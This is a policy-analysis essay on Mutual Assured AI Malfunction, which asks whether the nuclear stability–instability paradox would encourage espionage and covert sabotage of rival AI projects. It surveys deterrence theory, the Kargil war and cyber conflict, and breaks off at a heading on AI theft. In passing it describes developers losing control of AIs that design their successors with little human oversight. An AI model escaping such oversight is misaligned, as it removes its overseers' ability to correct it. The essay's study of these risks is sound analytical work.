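# Does the stability–instability paradox undermine Mutual Assured AI Malfunction?

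## What Mutual Assured AI Malfunction proposes

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a form of deterrence in which states refrain from trying to gain dominance through artificial intelligence because their rivals would sabotage the attempt. Dan Hendrycks, director of the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, described it in "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Nuclear strategists have long debated a stability–instability paradox, the claim that the more stable deterrence is at the highest level of violence, the less stable it is at lower levels. The question is whether MAIM would similarly lead states to give up all-out attempts at dominance but spy, steal and sabotage more than before, and whether that would undermine MAIM.

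### Deterrence and mutual assured destruction

A state deters an adversary by convincing it in advance that an act isn't worth committing. The state can threaten punishment that would outweigh the adversary's gains, or it can practise denial by making the act likely to fail. Swan's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* illustrates denial with a car owner who fits an anti-theft device, or leaves nothing valuable inside, so that a thief chooses an easier target. RAND's *Deterring Russia and Iran* treats a military's ability to reinforce a region quickly as a signal of denial, and the positioning of extra strike forces as a threat of punishment.

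Mutual assured destruction (MAD) works by punishment. Each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, so neither gains by striking. A large arsenal does not guarantee the ability to retaliate. In 1941 the United States had B-17 bombers in the Philippines, partly to deter Japan with the threat of a counterattack. The aircraft were lined up for take-off and, according to Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a lecture on deterrence, made such an attractive target that they drew the attack they were meant to prevent. In RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), the strategist Albert Wohlstetter wrote that deterring an attack "means being able to strike back in spite of it", and that matching the enemy bomb for bomb does not ensure that ability.

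Nuclear powers acquired it through a secure second strike, meaning forces that could survive a first strike and retaliate. The standard example is missile submarines, which an enemy is unlikely to find all at once. MAD also requires each side to leave its own population exposed, which strikes most people as perverse. But a state with shelters for everyone, or a working missile shield, would have less to fear from retaliation and so more freedom to attack. MAIM similarly requires states to leave their datacentres exposed.

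### From superintelligence to sabotage

The argument for MAIM begins with superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a state that builds superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of it, and if it loses control, the security of every state is at risk, including its own. A rival therefore has reason to stop the project even if it doesn't know which will happen.

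Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, spell out the danger from a state that keeps control. With sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers, it could field new weapons faster than anyone could answer them, and some of these might neutralise a rival's nuclear forces. Promises would not help. Russia, they note, would take no comfort from an American assurance that the system was for peaceful use. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives the reason: once the United States held such a lead, the ordinary international pressures that keep a state to its word would no longer bind it. (Oscar Delaney is a researcher at the think tank IAPS; "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.)

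Some scholars doubt that even a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures would thwart the attempt, and Delaney points out that an almost perfect disarming strike might still leave dozens of warheads for retaliation. The argument for MAIM depends on what rivals fear, so these doubts weaken it less than one might expect. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to strike. Delaney considers a case in which America leads and China is behind, and puts the chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment at about 70%.

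Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) proposes sabotage as the response to an intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous AI research in which AIs design the next generation of AIs. This is the red line because a recursion could turn a small lead into a decisive one. American and Chinese developers may be only months apart, but a state whose research ran at machine speed could widen that gap until nobody else could close it. Developers would also be most likely to lose control of their AIs during a recursion, when AIs would be free to design their successors with little human oversight.

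The line between AI-assisted research and recursion is blurry. Hendrycks and Khoja define the two as distinct, but Rendall and colleagues suggest that coding agents' current role in AI engineering may already be an early stage of recursion. A state could move gradually from one to the other, and Delaney raises the possibility that it would do so deliberately, in steps too small to provoke anyone. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worries instead that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that states could agree on an earlier line if this one proved too late. They also say that deterrence often works even when the line is blurry. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring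 a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. This example is at most suggestive, since a rival might have other reasons to leave the grid alone.

It is harder to settle whether states would really attack. Rendall and colleagues note that states have resorted to preventive war when they feared a rival's decisive advantage, but they also give reasons for doubt. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not be enough, and it is hard to picture China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues nonetheless think that either country might risk nuclear war to keep the other from a decisive advantage, especially if the other's leading AIs were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion. Hendrycks and Khoja base their case on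 the fact that intelligence services routinely spy on rival technology and cyber commands routinely prepare to disrupt it, even when little is at stake. This is a persuasive reason to expect espionage and cyberattacks, but a much weaker reason to expect a leader to order a missile strike.

The means of sabotage, at least, seem to exist. Frontier AI development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in datacentres too large and hot to put underground easily. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja called security at most laboratories remarkably lax and judged that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. A developer would have to spend time and money fixing these weaknesses while its competitors spent theirs on getting ahead.

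The deterrent effect should follow because a state that expects its rivals to wreck a project before completion has little reason to start. This is mainly deterrence by denial. Hendrycks and Khoja insist that MAIM differs from MAD because it relies on preemption, which they compare to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and does not depend on retaliation. It also does not depend on attribution, because the risk of losing the project deters whether or not anyone can name the saboteur. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which MAIM's three authors wrote for TIME, departs from this account by urging the United States to make clear that a rival's destabilising project "will provoke retaliation".

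Denial alone may also be too weak. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state which halts its own programme loses about as much as a state whose programme a rival destroys, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state would lose more by trying than this objection assumes, because it would have to pay for hardening (making the project more difficult to spy on, sabotage or destroy). They add that pressing on through repeated warnings would confirm the state's hostile intentions and invite a graver response, which reintroduces punishment as a deterrent.

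Because both sides face the threat, it should slow them both. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) contrasts this with a race, in which each state tries to hold its rival back while speeding itself up.

### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder ranks hostile acts from mildest to gravest, with thresholds between the rungs. King Mallory of RAND considers deterrence across several domains of warfare successful when an opponent has no incentive to start or escalate a conflict at any threshold. MAIM sets a lower standard, since states would use the lower rungs to monitor a rival's AI project and, if necessary, stop it. The proposal's term for any attack on a rival's AI project is a "maiming attack."

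Espionage is the lowest rung of the escalation ladder. A state spies to learn what its rival is building and how close a recursion may be. States already spy routinely, and spying damages nothing, but without it they would not know when to act.

The next rung is covert sabotage, in which the state interferes with the rival's work so that training fails or the finished model performs poorly. The victim may be unable to tell an attack from an ordinary fault. The paper's examples include insiders who tamper with training data or with model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model.

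An attacker who escalates to an overt cyberattack tries to disrupt a datacentre, or the services it depends on, in a way that everyone can see. This visibility lets the attack serve as a warning, but it also makes it much harder for the victim's leaders not to respond.

The next step is kinetic attack, the physical destruction of datacentres. This would cross the threshold into armed force, quite possibly on the soil of a nuclear power. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write that some leaders may contemplate it if milder measures fail, but that it is probably unnecessary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also read it as a last resort.

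The top rung is broader hostilities, in which a state threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI. Here the ladder merges with the older escalation ladders for conventional and nuclear war. Delaney includes killing researchers and using nuclear weapons among the possible actions, but thinks actions become much less likely as their severity increases.

Delaney also argues that escalating one step at a time lets a state show that it is serious, make its limits clear, and leave time to negotiate before the next step. China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, so American leaders might take another for a bluff.

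### Measures to keep the standoff stable

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the standoff will need active maintenance. They want rivals to clarify the escalation ladder in advance, so that the victim of a cyberattack on an AI project does not mistake it for the start of a general war. They also want companies to build large datacentres far from cities, where a strike would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider conflict.

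They also ask states not to fortify their AI projects, just as MAD requires states not to shield their populations. A heavily protected project would look like preparation for a bid for dominance, and it would leave rivals without milder ways to stop it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if frontier projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, a situation they call dangerously unstable.

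Inspection would let states rely less on spies. Hendrycks and Khoja mention checks on the location of AI chips and AI-assisted inspection of datacentres, and they expect such methods eventually to supplement espionage and sabotage as the basis of deterrence. A state that could tell an ordinary commercial service from a bid for dominance would be less likely to attack the wrong target. Hendrycks and Khoja also want governments to track advanced chips and stop smuggling, because deterrence works only on those who respond to threats, and a terrorist group with enough chips might not.

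These aims conflict in at least one place. To keep dangerous AI from terrorists, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that developers guard model weights like classified intelligence, because whoever copies them has the model. But the deterrent works only if projects remain vulnerable to attack by other states. Security would therefore have to be strong enough to stop a criminal gang but weak enough for a foreign intelligence service to get through. Delaney argues that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should not want laboratories to reach security level 5, the top of a RAND scale, which is meant to withstand the most capable states.

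Hendrycks and Khoja present MAIM as temporary. It would hold off destabilising projects for "some years", until states can move to a form of deterrence that they can verify more reliably. MAIM would add to MAD rather than replace it. States would keep their nuclear arsenals, and rivals would share a vulnerability in their AI projects as well as the nuclear vulnerability they have shared since the Cold War.

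### A forecast and a recommendation

Delaney separates two claims that commentators have often confused. Descriptive MAIM is the forecast that the United States will not develop superintelligence alone, because threats or attacks will prevent it. Normative MAIM is the recommendation that people try to bring about the safest likely path, in which the United States and China advance slowly together under the continuing threat of sabotage. The same reasoning applies to any pair of rivals.

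Delaney breaks the forecast into three premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones hold. The premises are that China expects a sole American superintelligence to disempower it (about 70%), that China then attacks and delays American AI by at least six months (about 60%), and that the United States then backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%). Multiplying these gives roughly 25%. The estimates are one researcher's judgements, and they may understate deterrence in the strict sense, because the second premise requires an attack and a perfectly effective threat would never have to be carried out. Delaney allows that the United States might choose not to race.

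Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make both claims, and they state the forecast more strongly. "Superintelligence Strategy" says that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers; in TIME, they expected it to become the default as nations became aware of the possibility. A commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, the post announcing the paper on the forum LessWrong, complained that the three kept presenting things they wanted to happen as inevitable, as if to create a self-fulfilling prophecy.

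The recommendation needs its own defence, because someone could find the forecast convincing and still think the regime too dangerous to encourage. According to Delaney, whether to encourage it depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a joint slowdown would improve the odds of making superintelligence safe, and how one values a future shared by America and China compared with one dominated by America. The forecast already includes a good deal of espionage and covert sabotage, so more of either would not refute it. But they would count against the recommendation if they made war more likely or the bid for dominance harder to deter.

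## The stability–instability paradox in nuclear strategy

The British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart wrote in 1954 that the hydrogen bomb made limited war more likely to the extent that it made full-scale war less likely, as Krepon recounts in *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia*. Glenn Snyder gave the argument its standard form in a 1965 essay, *The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror*. If both sides knew that neither could disarm the other with a first strike, they would feel freer to fight with conventional weapons, or even to use a few nuclear ones. Robert Jervis wrote in his 1984 book *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* that as the two sides become safer from all-out nuclear war, the balance between them "will become less stable at lower levels of violence."

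### How stability could encourage small wars

Once both sides have a secure second strike, starting an all-out nuclear war would be suicidal, so neither can credibly threaten to start one over a border province or a distant ally. An adversary that wants the province can take it and expect, at worst, a conventional war. The arsenals still deter a nuclear attack, but they do little to deter lesser attacks.

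The United States had this problem in Europe, where it relied on nuclear threats to make up for what it saw as Soviet superiority on the ground. In 1955, according to S. Paul Kapur's *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (2005), NATO had fewer than 25 effective divisions, while the Soviet Union had about 30 in Eastern Europe and at least 60 more behind them. Later analysts questioned whether the Soviet advantage was as large as it looked. As Soviet nuclear forces grew, an American president had more reason to hesitate before risking American cities for French or German ones. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev used this argument when he threatened to act against Berlin between 1958 and 1962.

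The United States responded by deliberately making nuclear escalation more likely. It stationed troops in Europe partly as a trip wire, and it put tactical nuclear weapons where NATO would have to use them or lose them to an invading army. It also planned limited nuclear strikes, which a president might more plausibly order than an all-out attack. Kroenig and Trager (2015), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, point out that strategists described these policies as "coupling" a conventional war to a nuclear one and avoided the word "destabilize."

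So governments took the paradox seriously enough to build forces around it. It is less clear whether it described Soviet behaviour, since the Soviet Union never invaded Western Europe. Kapur attributes this to the American measures. But Jervis thought the Soviet Union was basically satisfied with what it had, and if so, there may have been little threat of invasion to deter.

Kroenig and Trager turn the argument into a formal model. Two states each decide whether to start a conventional war, and if one begins, each decides whether to launch a nuclear first strike. If one state could destroy most of the other's arsenal, it would be tempted to strike during a war, and its enemy, expecting this, would want to strike even sooner. Both can see that a conventional war would turn nuclear, so neither starts one. Secure arsenals remove the temptation to strike first, so conventional war becomes possible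 again whenever a dissatisfied state expects its losses to be low enough.

### The risk that a small war gets out of hand

In that model, nuclear war happens only if somebody chooses it. The economist Thomas Schelling thought this left out the main danger. He argued that instead of threatening deliberate suicide, a state can start or join a fight that might escalate even though neither side wants it to. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". If leaders fear such an accident, nuclear arsenals deter small wars as well as large ones.

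A war can escalate like this in several ways. An early-warning system may give a false alarm when an attack seems plausible, or a local commander may exceed orders. Conventional strikes may also hit the communications that control an enemy's nuclear forces, so that the enemy fears losing its ability to retaliate and fires while it can. Forces may also stray by accident, as when an American U-2 spy plane flew over the Soviet Union during the Cuban missile crisis because of a navigational error.

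Snyder raised this objection himself in the same essay. He thought the first effect, in which a stable nuclear balance frees states to fight at lower levels, was probably the stronger, but that fear of gradual escalation heavily qualified it. Jervis gave this fear more weight. In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, published four years after his book, he argued that a state could not safely use a local military advantage to push a rival out of areas the rival cared about deeply, because the clash might escalate. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), a review of recent books that doubt whether nuclear weapons transformed world politics, finds that even these books support the idea that the risk of inadvertent escalation discourages war.

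Jervis cites Alexander George and Richard Smoke, who studied cases in which deterrence failed and found that, with very few exceptions, the challenging state believed it could calculate the risks and control the unacceptable ones. Jervis argues from this that nuclear weapons induce caution because they make such confidence harder to sustain. The finding also shows that some leaders are confident anyway.

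Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, models the accidental route. At every moment of a conventional war there is some chance, n, that it turns nuclear. There is also a chance that it ends conventionally, which Schram sets at α/(p(1 − p)), where p is the defender's probability of winning and α is a constant. Lopsided wars therefore end quickly and evenly matched ones drag on. The probability that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is the first rate divided by the sum of the two:

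n / (n + α/(p(1 − p)))

If n and α are equal, this comes to 20% when the sides are evenly matched and about 8% when one of them has a 90% chance of winning. These numbers only illustrate the formula, since nobody knows the real rates. The danger grows with the time spent fighting, so a state that fears escalation may stay out of a war altogether, or it may use overwhelming force to finish one quickly, which is how Schram explains the Soviet repression of the Hungarian revolution in 1956.

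Schram also finds that the risk can weaken deterrence. Because the risk makes war worse for both sides, it may discourage the challenger from attacking, but it may also discourage the defender from fighting back. A challenger who expects the defender to give way has less reason to hold off.

The paradox depends on whether leaders believe that a limited conflict will stay limited. If they are confident that a border clash won't escalate, a stable nuclear balance lets them start one with little fear of nuclear war. If they think that any clash could end in a nuclear exchange, they have reason to avoid even a border clash. Their belief may be wrong, and it may change during a crisis.

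Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "stability". Kroenig and Trager call a nuclear balance stable when neither side has a first-strike advantage, while Kapur calls it stable when a conventional war is unlikely to turn nuclear. Two states can have the first kind without the second, because missile submarines remove much of the incentive to strike first but don't prevent false alarms or stop a commander from disobeying orders.

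### Kargil and the fighting of May 2025

India and Pakistan are the usual modern example of the paradox, but Kapur argues that most scholars have misread the case. Pakistan wants to change the borders in Kashmir, which both countries claim, but it has the weaker army. When Kapur wrote, India had about 1.17 million active troops to Pakistan's 550,000. Pakistan might match India for the first few weeks of a war, while Indian units were still moving to the border, but India would win decisively over several months.

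India hesitates to answer a small Pakistani attack with a full-scale invasion because the war might well turn nuclear, and this hesitation makes small attacks safer for Pakistan. If nuclear escalation were very unlikely, India could invade, and Pakistan would have good reason not to provoke it. The risk of nuclear war also draws in foreign governments, which Pakistan hopes will press India for a settlement. The Soviet Union, by contrast, was the stronger side on the ground, so a low risk of nuclear escalation would have helped it.

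Kapur's main case is the Kargil war. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. In early 1999 Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and seized a strip of Indian-held territory 8 to 12 kilometres deep along a 150-kilometre front. India raised its force in the area from fewer than 10 infantry battalions to more than 50 and fought its way uphill. But it ruled out a wider war, unlike in 1965, when it answered an attack on Kashmir by attacking Pakistan elsewhere. More than 1,000 people died in battle before Pakistan withdrew in July under a US-brokered arrangement. Pakistan had lost hundreds of soldiers and was diplomatically isolated.

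Kapur relies largely on interviews from 2004 for the Pakistani side. Benazir Bhutto, twice prime minister, told him that senior officers had been sure India "could not resort to conventional war" over Pakistan's support for insurgents in Kashmir, because Pakistan had a nuclear deterrent. Jalil Jilani, a senior foreign ministry official, said that India had been deterred by the constant risk of a conventional conflict getting out of hand. These statements are recollections, and Bhutto was out of office during Kargil, but they closely match Kapur's account. They fit the ordinary version of the paradox much less well, because the officers were counting on India to fear escalation.

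Other scholars still think the paradox explains the case. Šumit Ganguly wrote that Kargil conformed closely to it, and more recently Cohen has argued that nuclear South Asia strongly resembles Cold War Europe. According to Krepon, an Indian government review of the war concluded that nuclear weapons might have ruled out a major war but left room for conflict below some threshold, which Pakistan exploited.

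The two readings differ less than they appear to. Kapur accepts that Pakistan could attack only because a limited incursion was unlikely to bring an immediate nuclear response. On his account, limited war could be kept separate from nuclear war but full-scale war could not, and Pakistan needed both to be true. Kargil is also an imperfect test of Snyder's claim, which concerns states with secure second-strike forces. Krepon, writing five years after the war, did not think either country was yet fully assured of having them.

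India has since become less restrained. On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck what it described as militant sites in Pakistani-administered Kashmir and in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. Over the next three days the two countries attacked each other with missiles, drones and artillery, and India hit Pakistani air bases. A ceasefire followed on 10 May.

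Kapur's article anticipates part of this. It reports that after Kargil, many Indian policymakers came to believe that Pakistan was exaggerating the nuclear danger. A senior Indian officer told Kapur they thought Pakistan would not use nuclear weapons "until it is half gone". A government that believes this is likely to retaliate more forcefully, and India did. But the ordinary paradox also predicts such strikes between two nuclear powers that think they can fight without risking nuclear war. The quick ceasefire is just as ambiguous. The two governments may have stopped because they feared escalation, or because each had done enough to claim success.

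### Statistical tests

Single cases can't show whether nuclear powers fight more small conflicts than they otherwise would, so several researchers have compared many pairs of states. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Robert Rauchhaus, 2009) examined pairs of states year by year to estimate how the odds of war and of lesser disputes changed when one or both had nuclear weapons. The odds of war fell steeply when both states had them, but lower-level disputes remained common. War became more likely when only one state had them. Rauchhaus took the results together as support for the paradox.

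Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller disagreed in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015). They noted that the earlier work implied that two nuclear states were some 2.7 million times less likely to go to war than other pairs. That figure is not credible, because wars between nuclear powers are so rare that the usual statistical model becomes unreliable and can return an enormous effect from very little evidence. Using methods better suited to rare events, Bell and Miller found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars, and not significantly more or less likely to have low-level conflicts. They found more low-level conflict when only one state had nuclear weapons, which they attributed to states widening their interests after acquiring the weapons, not to weaker states using them as a shield.

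If Bell and Miller are right, both halves of the paradox lose their statistical support, although a non-significant result from so few nuclear pairs doesn't show that there is no effect. Kroenig and Trager also object to the study design, because Rauchhaus and others compared nuclear-armed states with states that had no nuclear weapons, whereas the paradox is about how stable the balance is between nuclear-armed states.

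Kroenig and Trager's own test covers only pairs of nuclear-armed states between 1950 and 1992. They code a pair as stable if each state could deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland, and as unstable if one of them couldn't. Militarised disputes were about ten times as likely in stable pairs, a 950% increase in probability. Kroenig and Trager controlled for other causes of conflict. They also checked whether states had built longer-range forces because they already expected trouble, and concluded that this did not explain the result.

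This is the most direct of the three tests, and its result is striking, but it rests on only 46 disputes. These include threats and shows of force as well as fighting, so the finding is partly about how often nuclear powers threaten each other. The measure of stability is also crude, because weapons that can reach an enemy's homeland may not survive a first strike, as Wohlstetter warned in 1958. Kroenig and Trager also tried a measure based on each side's share of the warheads, which comes a little closer to the theory. Their data end before India and Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests, so they don't include Kargil.

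### Cyber conflict

In *Coercion through Cyberspace*, Lindsay and Gartzke extend the paradox to attacks on computer networks. They argue that the threat of serious retaliation, including military retaliation, discourages the gravest cyberattacks but leaves room for many lesser ones. States can spy, steal and harass at little risk as long as they stay below the point at which a victim would respond with force.

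Known incidents are consistent with this. Cyber espionage is constant, while cyberattacks that cause serious physical damage are rare. The best-known exception is Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant and that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It was covert and did not lead to war. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the case is weak evidence of how two nuclear powers would treat each other.

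Gartzke, one of the two scholars, offered a simpler explanation for the same record. In *The Myth of Cyberwar*, he argued that cyberattacks alone cannot conquer territory and can seldom coerce anyone, so states will mostly use them to support conventional force. If so, states may avoid devastating cyberattacks, even without a threat of retaliation, because they would gain little from them. Counting incidents can't show which explanation is right. Better evidence would be a case in which a government had a useful and destructive cyberattack ready and held back for fear of the response, but governments rarely publish such decisions.

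Cyber conflict may also be hard to separate from the levels above it. Schram cites recent research suggesting that states' responses to cyber vulnerabilities may add to the risk of accidental nuclear escalation. A state that finds an intruder in a military network may be unable to tell whether the intruder came to copy files or to disable the network in a war. If the network helps control nuclear weapons, the state has reason to assume that the intruder plans to disable it.

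## Does the paradox carry over to AI projects?

Nobody appears to have argued in print that the stability–instability paradox undermines MAIM. Iskander Rehman comes closest, in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Rehman recommends Cold War writing on the paradox to policymakers who worry about AI and stability, provided they read it with discernment, but does not apply the paradox to MAIM. Several writers have made parts of the argument, which are put together below. "Top level" means the act that a regime chiefly exists to deter, which is all-out nuclear war for MAD and a bid for AI dominance for MAIM.

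1. MAIM is stable at the top level. States expect rivals to sabotage a bid for dominance, so they don't make one.
2. Some hostile acts against AI projects fall below the threshold for a grave response, because they are too small or too easy to deny.
3. States gain from these sub-threshold acts.

Therefore, the more stable MAIM is at the top level, the more spying, theft and covert sabotage it invites.

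*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, accepts the first premise. The RAND political scientist Karl Mueller has made the best case for the second, and the third is based on the record of AI theft. The inference from these premises comes from Glenn Snyder. Hendrycks and Khoja don't mention the paradox in their reply to critics, though several of their answers are relevant to it.

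The premises don't establish that the paradox carries over to AI projects. Snyder's argument works because the victim of a small attack might respond with nuclear weapons, so anything that makes this response less likely makes small attacks safer for the attacker. A bid for AI dominance is not a way of retaliating for a small attack. For example, a country that catches a foreign spy in one of its laboratories doesn't start an intelligence recursion to punish the spy's government.

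So stability under MAIM would have to encourage small attacks in some other way. It might make them more valuable, since a state that cannot win by racing ahead may try to gain by stealing. It might also make them safer. If no government is seeking dominance, and each believes this of the others, a government that finds an intruder will probably assume that the intruder came to copy files, whereas in a tenser period it might assume sabotage.

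### Is MAIM stable at the top level?

Rehman, Mueller and their RAND colleague Michael Mazarr reject the first premise. In a 2025 commentary they argued that nobody would know when a rival's AI had become dangerous enough to attack. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia and could easily misread what it saw, and the result might be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds that peace under MAD depended on neither side being able to get away with a first strike, whereas MAIM makes first strikes an established practice.

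Rehman illustrates the problem of detection with the first Soviet nuclear test. British and American weather aircraft fitted with paper filters collected radioactive samples in the days and weeks after the explosion, but some senior officials in Washington still did not believe the result. A recursion would leave no such trace. Jason Ross Arnold similarly argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge.

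Hendrycks and Khoja think most comparisons with MAD are misplaced. Wildeford and Delaney objected in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that retaliation and attribution would be less reliable under MAIM than under MAD. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that preemption needs neither. They agree with the RAND critics that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks, but they blame this on the race to superintelligence. They think MAIM would reduce the danger by adding inspection, talks and an agreed ladder of responses. *Against racing to AGI* supports part of this defence, since it finds that the risk of escalation rises in a race as well as under a deterrence regime.

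This is a better answer to Wildeford than to Mazarr. A regime that doesn't depend on retaliation can still be unstable if each side has to decide, on poor evidence, whether to strike first. Preemption makes that decision urgent, because a state that waits too long may lose its chance. Mazarr points out that a country that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could block the attack. If the top level is unstable, the first premise fails whether MAIM or the race is to blame, though the difference matters for policy.

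If the RAND critics are right, the paradox doesn't apply, because there is no stability at the top level to encourage recklessness below it. States might still spy more than before, but they would do it out of fear. The more serious objection would then be that MAIM could lead nuclear powers into war by mistake. It is hard to argue strongly both that MAIM is too unstable and that its stability invites minor aggression.

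Mazarr also doubts that there will be a distinct top level. He expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", at different times in different fields, with no single moment that offers a chance of hegemony. He adds that most reports on Chinese official thinking suggest that experts there also see the competition as gradual. If progress is gradual, it may be impossible to say which step is the bid for hegemony that MAIM should deter, and the paradox lacks the clear difference between levels it depends on.

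The RAND critics' alternatives may not avoid the paradox. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and to hide, disperse and protect their AI infrastructure so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. Mazarr compares this resilience to the guaranteed retaliation that kept the nuclear peace. But Snyder expected guaranteed retaliation to lead to more small conflicts, so if the paradox counts against MAIM, it may also count against these proposals.

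### Attacks too small or too deniable to answer

The second premise is better supported. Mueller argues for it in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). No state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, and crippling the whole sector would take more than a few low-casualty strikes, so nuclear and conventional forces probably discourage an attack on that scale. But Mueller is certain that, below some threshold, more subtle, limited or ambiguous attacks would carry little or no risk of a nuclear response. Nobody can be sure in advance where that threshold lies, possibly not even the government that would have to respond.

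Threats of retaliation work badly against an attacker who expects to stay hidden. Denial has a weakness too. Mueller notes in a footnote that it discourages an attack only if attempting one takes some investment, and some attacks on AI would take very little. If a hacking attempt requires almost no resources, a tiny chance of success may be enough to justify it. Even retaliation in kind may fail, because a state that is losing the AI race might gladly accept damage to its own projects in exchange for damaging its rival's. Mueller compares this trade to giving up a rook for the opponent's queen.

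Mueller adds the qualification that attacks small or subtle enough to hide may also achieve less. This seems right for sabotage. An insider can delay the victim somewhat by spoiling one training run, but will probably attract attention by spoiling ten. The point is less convincing for theft, since a spy who copies a file unnoticed gets the same file as one who is caught.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, recommends a clearly defined escalation ladder, which may make the threshold easier to exploit. Mueller warns that an explicit red line can let an opponent safely come right up to it, when a vaguer threat might have kept the opponent well away. Hendrycks and Khoja want some ambiguity, along with continuing talks to clarify how each side would respond to specific developments. They can't have the full benefit of both ambiguity and clarity, because the better a state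 understands which attacks its rival will tolerate, the less it has to fear from committing them.

Governments may tolerate less than an attacker expects. Rehman warns that even in peacetime, a government might consider it a grave provocation if someone broke into an AI company's network, corrupted its training data, or coerced or assassinated its scientists. The United States has not publicly said which companies are off limits, or whether its nuclear umbrella would cover key computing infrastructure in a war. Rehman fears that adversaries will exploit this silence, but the silence could also lead one of them to misjudge the American response.

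A covert attack may also contribute to war long after it succeeds. Rendall and colleagues note that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already compromised its systems. Both sides might then go to war believing they have a good chance of winning.

### When sabotage is the deterrent

Under MAD, small wars are an unwelcome side effect of the peace between nuclear powers and do nothing to prevent a nuclear war. Under MAIM, low-level conflict is itself the deterrent, because states hold back from a bid for dominance only if they expect others to spy on it and sabotage it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) distinguishes two ways such a regime could keep AI capabilities low. States could carry out the sabotage, or the threat alone could lead them to police themselves. In the first case, frequent sabotage is how the regime works, so it isn't a failure in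 the way that a border war is a failure of peace.

This suggests a second reading of the paradox, in which MAD is the top level and MAIM is the low-level conflict that MAD permits. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make clear that MAIM would not displace MAD. China can threaten to ruin an American training run because it doesn't expect the United States to start a nuclear war over one, and the United States can threaten China for the same reason. This reading also closes the gap in the original argument, since the victim of sabotage could conceivably order a nuclear strike in response. MAIM then depends on the paradox holding, at least to some degree.

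That leads to a dilemma. If states can attack AI projects with little fear of nuclear escalation, their threat to sabotage a bid for dominance is credible, but they will also use sabotage often and for lesser purposes. If they do fear escalation, they will hesitate to attack any project, including a real bid for dominance, and a state that wants to make such a bid can take advantage of this. James Fearon, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that a nuclear state can counter any coercive threat over a sufficiently important matter by raising the risk of nuclear war. A government determined to finish its superintelligence project could respond to threats of sabotage in this way.

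States could escape the dilemma because the stakes differ. A state might accept a higher risk of war to stop a rival from dominating it than to copy a competitor's chip designs. Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States risked nuclear war to keep the balance of power from shifting. A moderate danger of escalation could discourage petty sabotage without discouraging the attack that MAIM depends on.

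But this requires states to know whether they are facing a real bid. A government that mistakes an ordinary commercial project for a recursion will run the larger risk for nothing, and one that misses a real recursion will do too little. The dispute over detection therefore matters here too, even if the RAND critics overstate the danger of a hair trigger.

### Theft of AI secrets

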